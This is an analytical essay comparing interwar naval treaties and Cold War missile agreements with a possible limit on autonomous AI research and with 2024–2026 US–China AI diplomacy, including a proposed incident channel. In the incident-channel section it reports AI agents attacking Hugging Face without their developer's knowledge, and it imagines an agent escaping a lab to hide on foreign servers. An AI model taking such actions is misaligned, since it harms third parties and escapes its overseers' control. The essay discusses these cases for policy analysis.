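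The naval treaties seem to have stopped a good deal of the competition rather than shifting all of it to other kinds of ship. The United States, Britain and Japan gave up about 1.78 million tons of capital ships between them. The limits they accepted in 1930 allowed them a combined 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers and 158,100 tons of submarines by the end of 1936, about a third of the tonnage they gave up. Adding their whole carrier allowance brings the total to 53%. These figures leave out light cruisers and destroyers, of which the three navies already had many, and some of the abandoned battleships were old ones due for scrap.

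The treaty limited carriers too, but its ceilings left plenty of room. U.S. Navy historians note that the signatories had nearly filled their battleship allowances while their carrier allowances were mostly empty. The treaty also let each country build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga. Japan converted the battlecruiser Akagi and, after an earthquake wrecked her sister ship, the battleship Kaga. Both Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

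The treaty didn't cause the rise of the carrier. Britain, Japan and the United States all had carriers in service or under construction when they signed it, and American bombers had sunk an anchored German battleship in a test in 1921. But the treaty left navies with large, fast hulls that they could finish only as carriers. Without it, the Lexington and the Akagi would have been battlecruisers, and the American and Japanese navies would probably have taken longer to learn what a large carrier could do.

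### Geneva, London and Japan's departure

The three largest naval powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The Washington treaty had added to the American demand for large cruisers by forbidding new fortifications in Guam and the Philippines, because ships without nearby bases have to carry more fuel. The conference failed, and Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers.

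A 1930 conference in London was more successful. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows how it closed one loophole. The Washington treaty had defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryūjō to weigh about 8,000. The new treaty counted carriers of any size. It also extended the break in battleship building to 1936 and set ceilings for the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. Japan got about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines, or 69.8% overall. These ceilings did not bind France and Italy, so a clause let the other three countries build more if an outsider's new ships threatened them.

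Competition then moved into smaller loopholes. Japan armed its Mogami-class "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed, and later replaced them with 8-inch guns. The treaty exempted warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan put heavy weapons on small torpedo boats. One of these, the Tomozuru, capsized in rough seas in 1934. Japan also built support ships that its shipyards could quickly turn into carriers.

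The original ratio was fairly good for Japan. exl.pages.dev's *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that Japan began the negotiations with 55% of America's capital ships and 18% of its GDP, so a limit of 60% was better than it could have expected from an unrestricted race. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, accepted this reasoning, but his naval aide Katō Kanji thought war with the United States was inevitable and Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible. Officers who shared Kanji's view resented the ratio, and they gained influence after the London treaty and Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931. According to Cultural Japan's catalogue of court exhibits, Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty and walked out of a second London conference in January 1936.

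Japan left the naval treaties because its leaders wanted an empire in China that the United States opposed, and because many of its officers would not accept permanent second place in the weapons they expected to fight with. The open categories were not the reason, since Japan had made good use of them. In 1937 Japan refused to limit its guns to 14 inches and started work on the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever built. American carrier aircraft sank it in 1945. With the limits gone, Japan had put resources back into battleships, which mattered less than they had in 1922.

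### Missiles and missile defences in 1972

The 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues takes the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as a model for keeping rival states vulnerable to each other. If one superpower could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would have reason to build more of them. The treaty's preamble therefore states that limiting defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended areas each, with up to 100 interceptors per area, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union had about 2,550 strategic warheads in 1972, so 100 interceptors that each destroyed one warhead would have stopped about 4% of them.

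The two countries signed a second agreement on the same day to limit offensive missiles for five years. Together, the two agreements are called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the second agreement froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) also capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side could check the other with satellites, and both promised not to hide anything from them.

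The agreement limited the number of launchers but, according to a NATO (1973) planning paper, placed almost no limits on the quality of missiles and none on bombers or cruise missiles. The one important exception was a generous limit on the size of missile silos, which could grow by 10–15%. A silo enlarged by 15% in every dimension would have about 50% more volume.

### More warheads on the same launchers

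A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) can hit several targets far apart. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives yearly counts of American warheads, and *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates the Soviet ones. The United States had about 1,710 missile launchers throughout the period.

| Year | US missile warheads | US warheads per launcher | Soviet strategic warheads, including bombers |
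|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2,726 | 1.6 | 2,036 |
| 1972 | 5,002 | 2.9 | 2,550 |
| 1975 | 7,022 | 4.1 | 3,565 |
| 1978 | 7,963 | 4.7 | 5,517 |

The Soviet total reached 7,488 in 1980 and 11,540 in 1989. Norris and Cochran assume that Soviet missiles carried the maximum number of warheads, so their figures may be somewhat high. The Pentagon's published estimate for the start of 1981 was 7,000.

The freeze cannot explain all of this increase, because much of it came first. The United States deployed Minuteman III, with three warheads on each missile, in 1970, and Poseidon, with up to ten, in 1971, according to the Naval Submarine League. About 43% of the American increase between 1969 and 1978 had happened by the end of 1972. Most of the Soviet increase came later, but the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history, says that the Soviet Union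 was already developing several of the new missiles when it signed the freeze.

The ABM Treaty should have weakened the case for multiple warheads, since one of their purposes was to overwhelm defences. But Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that both militaries also wanted them to destroy more of the other's weapons, a purpose the treaty left untouched. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later added that extra warheads were a fairly cheap way to modernise the force when Congress was reluctant to pay for more missiles. So the treaty's preamble was too optimistic, at least about the 1970s.

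Krepon also thinks the two governments could have banned multiple warheads by banning flight tests, which each could have monitored without inspectors on the other's territory. They didn't try seriously because both wanted the weapon. Henry Kissinger, who had handled the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Krepon thinks Kissinger probably did foresee them. Also in 1974, Kissinger negotiated a tentative limit of 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads for each side, but by then the weapons were central to American plans.

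Missiles with multiple warheads also made a first strike more tempting, as Kissinger explained in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. If each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200 and could keep 800 in reserve. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 SS-18 missiles, most of which could carry up to ten warheads, enough to aim about three warheads at every Minuteman silo.

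The freeze also pushed the competition in a safer direction by letting both countries replace old land-based missiles with missiles on submarines, which are much harder to destroy in a first strike. The submarine share of American missile warheads rose from 60% in 1969 to 72% in 1978, though the Poseidon submarine missile would have raised it even without the freeze.

The 1972 SALT agreement may have kept the Soviet Union from building some weapons. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing notes from the month of the signing, estimates that the Soviet Union could have had 80–85 modern missile submarines within five years without the agreement, which limited it to 62. According to the notes, however, the Soviets might not have meant to build any more land-based missiles.

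### After the American withdrawal

The United States opened the one missile defence site the ABM Treaty allowed it in 1975 and closed it within months, while the Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow. Neither built a nationwide defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), which campaigns for arms control, says the treaty helped make later arms reductions possible. It may have, but large reductions came only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy, nearly two decades after the treaty.

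The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. It then built interceptors in Alaska and California and put others on ships, while Russia developed its S-500 defence system, according to the encyclopedia entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking, and in 2010 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. This suggests that the treaty was not the only thing holding back an arms race.

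Russia responded later and in a different form. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new weapons designed to evade defences, including the Poseidon torpedo, and said they were an answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He might have wanted such weapons anyway. The United States had only 44 long-range interceptors on land by then, too few to threaten Russia's deterrent, so the years after 2002 are a poor test of how a rival would respond to a strong defence.

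### Whether the treaties bought useful years

Historians disagree about the naval treaties. A 1991 U.S. Naval Institute article cites them as an example of how arms control at sea can benefit everyone. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Warships After Washington, the naval historian John Jordan, unlike many earlier writers, thinks the Washington treaty was not disastrous for any signatory, because it set a stable ratio and so avoided a race. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the treaty "but a truce" and notes that the battleships it regulated became the main targets at Pearl Harbor.

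A 14-year truce can be worth having. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article on the end of the treaties, traces the race that led to Pearl Harbor to the failure of the 1936 conference, which suggests that the earlier limits had been restraining the competition. But they weren't the only restraint. The United States didn't build up to its treaty limits until the mid-1930s because Congress wouldn't pay for it, and the Depression made everyone poorer.

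The naval treaties bought years that were useful to governments that wanted to save money, but less useful for settling the quarrel between Japan and the United States over China. The missile agreements also bought time, and that period ended better because Soviet policy changed. The limits did not bring about the political change on which lasting peace depended in either case. Hendrycks and Khoja have a more modest aim for a pause in the race to superintelligence, which is to gain enough time to develop better verification.

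### Where effort barred from autonomous research would go

Battleships and missile silos were large, countable and already built, unlike fully autonomous AI research. A government may find it easier to give up something it doesn't yet have, but its rival will have more trouble checking that it has done so.

If both countries barred automated AI research but left chips, military systems and AI-assisted research open, some of the effort would probably go into commerce, because AI companies would still have customers who wanted better software. This is an advantage over the naval case, where admirals who couldn't build battleships still wanted warships. Effort could also go into hacking or finding an enemy's mobile missile launchers, which would be closer to the navies' turn to aircraft carriers. Governments would have to pay for much of the military work, so it needn't absorb all the money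 that private investors now put into AI.

AI-assisted research is the most worrying outlet for competition because it is a close substitute for what the limit would forbid. A navy that kept to the treaty gave something up, because a treaty cruiser could not match a battleship. A laboratory that kept a few people in charge of almost fully automated research might comply with the limit without giving anything up.

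Multiple warheads are the better comparison here. A rule that a person must supervise the research, with no limit on how many AI agents each person directs, would be like a treaty that limits launchers but not the warheads on each one. American engineers took nine years to go from 1.6 warheads per launcher to 4.7, and they had to build new missiles. A company with enough chips could go from ten agents per researcher to 100 by running more copies of the same model. The researchers would struggle to check so much work, which would slow the research but also weaken their supervision.

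The permitted chips would also make it easy to break out of the agreement. Lexington entered service almost six years after the Washington treaty, which a country could leave only with two years' notice. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice. If the length of the tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, it will grow nearly threefold in six months and 64-fold in two years.

Governments could try to close the gap by also limiting how much of the research AI does, or how much compute companies use for that research. Rivals did extend a limit to a close substitute in the London treaty, but it took them eight years and one failed conference. Multiple warheads would have been easiest to limit before their flight tests finished. Anthropic already uses AI in most of its research, so negotiators would be asking companies to give up a way of working they depend on.

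## Guardrails and managed competition between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have not signed an AI treaty like those that capped battleships and missile launchers. But since 2019, several policymakers have argued for a looser arrangement in which the two countries keep competing and use rules, habits and hotlines to avoid a war.

### Competing within limits

Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, two former Obama administration officials, set out the idea of managed competition in their Foreign Affairs essay *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019). They thought the United States had been wrong to hope that trade and diplomacy would change China's political system. They also rejected a new Cold War, because containment had rested on the expectation that the Soviet Union would eventually collapse, and they saw no reason to expect that of China. They argued that the United States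 should aim to coexist with China on favourable terms and expect to manage competition indefinitely.

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, proposed a more detailed version called "managed strategic competition" in his essay *Short of War* (2021) and his book *The Avoidable War* (2022). It has four elements:

1. Each government learns the other's red lines, largely in private, and the two agree on ways to avoid crossing them by mistake.
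2. They compete openly for military, economic and technological strength.
3. They cooperate where their interests coincide, for instance on climate change, financial stability and nuclear proliferation.
4. A senior official of cabinet rank on each side watches over the arrangement, so that a quarrel in one area doesn't wreck the others.

As an example of the first element, Rudd suggested that Washington stop sending high-level visitors to Taiwan and that Beijing cut back its military exercises nearby. The United States and the Soviet Union had adopted such rules after the Cuban missile crisis, and Rudd wanted Washington and Beijing to do so without first going through a similar crisis.

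Rudd's second element is close to the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues would permit. But his red lines concern territory and military conduct, which other countries can observe. He leaves technology open to competition and makes no exception for superintelligence, so his plan could fully succeed while both countries raced to build it.

Sullivan became Joe Biden's national security adviser and Campbell his coordinator for Asia. In a video call in November 2021, Biden told Xi that the two countries needed "common-sense guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict. In practice, these were regular talks between senior officials and working communication lines between the two militaries. In October 2022 the same administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips. It considered this consistent with the guardrails, which were meant to keep the competition safe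 while it continued.

### Why Beijing objected to "competition"

Chinese officials refused for years to define the relationship by competition. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, compared the American idea of competition to a race in which one runner keeps trying to trip the other. He said guardrails meant that China should not respond when the United States attacked it, and that no guardrails would help if Washington kept speeding down the wrong road.

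American officials often report a Chinese comparison of crisis channels to seat belts that encourage reckless driving. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that foreign ships and aircraft could best avoid incidents by staying away from China's waters. Both countries' positions are self-interested. American forces operate near China's coast much more often than Chinese forces operate near America's, so rules that make encounters safer mostly help the United States, which wants to continue them.

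Xi's own formula is "a constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability", which in May 2026 he called a new vision to guide relations for the next three years and beyond (Asia Times, 2026). That period would cover the rest of Donald Trump's presidency. Nuclear strategists use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first or by rapidly building more weapons. Xi uses the term more broadly. In Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he describes healthy competition as a race in which each country tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers.

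Chinese scholars quoted in Global Times (2026) also connect the phrase to Taiwan and chip rules. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that how the United States handles Taiwan directly affects strategic stability, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said that Washington should take concrete steps over its new chip rules. So Beijing wants limits on the competition itself, including on arms sales and export controls, whereas Campbell and Sullivan mainly wanted to keep the competition from ending in war.

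The American government now uses Xi's phrase. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) accepted a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the American wording had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", adding a word that Chinese officials use constantly. But adopting the phrase doesn't seem to have changed American policy much. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met in November. The two governments agree on how to describe their relationship but not on what it forbids. Washington regarded the new controls as ordinary competition, while He considered them a source of friction that Washington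 had to remove.

### Calls that went unanswered

Guardrails of this kind have a poor record in crises between the two countries. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link, but the link cannot ensure that officials will answer.

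In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, including those between theatre commanders. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. By May 2023, the Pentagon had counted more than a dozen requests for senior meetings that China had declined or ignored since 2021.

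Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts at their summit in California in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke that December, the defence ministers in April 2024 and theatre commanders that September.

Beijing has evidently learned to use talks to reward good behaviour and to withhold them as punishment. China has been most likely to close a crisis line when relations are worst, which is when American officials consider it most useful. A Chinese officer may also be unable to say anything useful until the Party leadership has decided its position. This matters for AI because an autonomous agent could do a great deal of damage while each government is still deciding whether to talk.

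### Geneva and Lima

The California summit also led to the first official talks on AI between the two governments, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, then a White House official, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's North American department, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

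In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the Lima commitment was new mainly for China.

The promise not to let AI decide whether to start a nuclear war was fairly easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted that. It doesn't restrict AI that detects an incoming attack, chooses targets or recommends a response, and neither government agreed to let the other check its compliance. But the two governments have rarely made the same written commitment about AI. This one also shows that they most easily accept limits on how a government uses AI; limits on how capable AI may become would be much harder to agree on.

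### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The American account of the visit covers topics including aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted that Washington had made no similar announcement. The common ground seemed to be concern about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues expected the two powers to cooperate on this same danger.

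The two governments held a round of AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first AI dialogue, though they had held talks in Geneva two years earlier. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his name for AI in general, "exactly where it is", and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (The Tribune, *Super Intelligence will be a big topic*). At the White House that day, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, Trump told reporters after the talks that the leaders hadn't spent much time on AI, and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that China shared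 his position.

The visit nevertheless produced the most definite text so far. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In its statement of 26 September, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026).

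On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and said the countries should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. On the American side, Bessent comes closest to the senior official Rudd wanted. But he also negotiates over tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily spill into the AI talks that Rudd's fourth element is supposed to protect.

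Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI "always" under human control. The two sides also promised an action plan for strategic stability and more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what they would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

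Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview on 20 November. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start unless a human is involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries all three versions, which differ a good deal. Some warships have automatic guns that shoot at incoming missiles because a person would be too slow. The first version seems to forbid such guns if AI controls them, while the other two allow them.

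The agreement on military decisions appears in no written statement from the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two accounts of the year's AI diplomacy compare as follows:

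| Matter | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks (May) | Absent from the fact sheet | The Foreign Ministry announced them |
| AI talks (September) | In the fact sheet, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Confirmed, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel (September) | In the fact sheet | Chinese media confirmed it |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
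| Joint safeguards (November) | Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference | More cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control |
| Humans in military AI decisions (November) | Bessent described an agreement on television | Not in the written account of the meeting |

In Shenzhen the two leaders also met Vladimir Putin, and all three governments published a joint declaration. It repeats Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and commits the three countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that the other points, none of which concerns AI, cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace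 declaration*, dismisses the declaration as worthless. That may be too harsh, since China had resisted three-way nuclear talks for years, but the leaders agreed only to keep talking.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that American planners were already treating the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders in July. Officials have left mostly trade issues for Miami, including cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two sides may prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm goods, which could build trust for harder ones such as AI and chips. That approach is sensible, but AI may advance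 significantly before the talks reach it.

### What an incident channel would need

Of everything the two governments have agreed on, the incident channel is the easiest to imagine working. The kind of incident that might trigger it occurred last summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could have truthfully told Beijing for a week that it knew nothing about the attack.

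Triolo told VOA that each country would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. Some such rules exist, but they don't suit this purpose well. Since January 2026, California has required leading developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A report that arrives after two weeks would be of little help to diplomats in Washington. China's rules on network incidents require reports within hours, but they mainly cover attacks on an operator's own systems, so a Chinese company whose agent broke into someone else's systems might not think they applied.

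The governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A threshold based on harm would miss many research accidents. An agent that escaped from a laboratory and hid on servers abroad might do no visible damage for weeks, though a rival would perhaps want to hear about this kind of incident most.

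Technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new agencies would have to run the channel. They would need to read AI agents' logs, because an assurance alone does little to reduce suspicion. Suppose Beijing sees an intrusion and thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. If Washington would report 90% of real accidents but would also call 60% of deliberate attacks accidents, a message calling the intrusion an accident lowers Beijing's suspicion only to about 22%. If the message must come with logs that Washington could fake for only 10% of deliberate attacks, suspicion falls to about 5%.

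With the same made-up numbers, Beijing's suspicion rises from 30% to about 63% if no message comes through the channel, because it would have expected to hear about an accident. But the silence might only mean that the company hadn't yet noticed what its agents were doing. A government with slow domestic reporting could therefore look more guilty with a channel than without one.

There is a good precedent for a channel between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanently staffed centres to exchange notices about missile launches and arms control. Much of the traffic was routine, which kept the lines working and gave the staff practice. An AI channel that carried only emergencies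 might go unused for a year and then fail when someone needed it.

Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful during periods of tension if the two sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. China's record with military hotlines is a reason to doubt this. Routine use by technical staff might help, since a specialist sending a scheduled notice needs less political permission than a general taking a call in a crisis. Sisson adds that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, word should reach both leaders quickly, so the specialists would also need a fast way to contact them.

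### Superintelligence in the official texts

No public text from either government limits the pursuit of superintelligence in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. The May and September fact sheets, the Chinese accounts of the summits, the declaration with Putin and the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons all lack such a limit. This is easy to miss because Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" suggests talks about superintelligence. Under the published description, officials could discuss only chatbots and cyberattacks and still do what they had promised.

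Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control comes closest to a limit. Taken literally, it rules out a superintelligence that escapes its makers, and perhaps one that nobody could be sure of controlling. But a state could keep a superintelligence under control and use it to dominate everyone else, which is the other danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The reported agreement on military decisions has a similar gap. An American or Chinese company could run a fully autonomous research laboratory without launching a military operation or breaking any promise the two leaders have made.

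Trump says China asked for more than this in September and that he refused, but he is the only source for the request. Bessent has since said that the military agreement has nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, in which he wants American laboratories to keep their lead. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. According to VOA, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

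For now, any line against a superintelligence bid would therefore have to rest on threats alone. Hendrycks and colleagues might not mind, since they never expected states to rely on promises, but a written limit is useful even to a government that trusts nobody. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Washington complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty gave the United States a specific complaint and let the Soviet Union correct the problem without submitting to an attack. A Chinese government alarmed by automated research at Anthropic has no such clause to invoke. If it sabotaged the research, Americans would see an unprovoked attack on a company doing nothing illegal.

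Either government could use the incident channel, or the wider dialogue, to warn the other privately about what it would treat as a reason to act, and may already have done so. But the channel depends on each side telling the truth about accidents, and the covert sabotage in Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder works best if the victim mistakes it for an accident. If Chinese hackers ruined an American training run and Beijing denied it over the channel, Washington would have little reason to believe the next message, even if it was a true report of an escaped Chinese AI agent.

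The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could do more than the channel to help the two governments agree on a future limit, because they can't set a threshold until they can measure the same thing. American officials had also discussed letting each country preview the other's new models, according to The Tribune, though nobody had agreed to it by September. Tests that covered how well models do AI research, as well as how well they hack, would give both governments some warning of a bid for superintelligence. The results would also show Beijing how far ahead the American laboratories were. Washington has so far been reluctant to share that information, and it might frighten Beijing more than reassure it.
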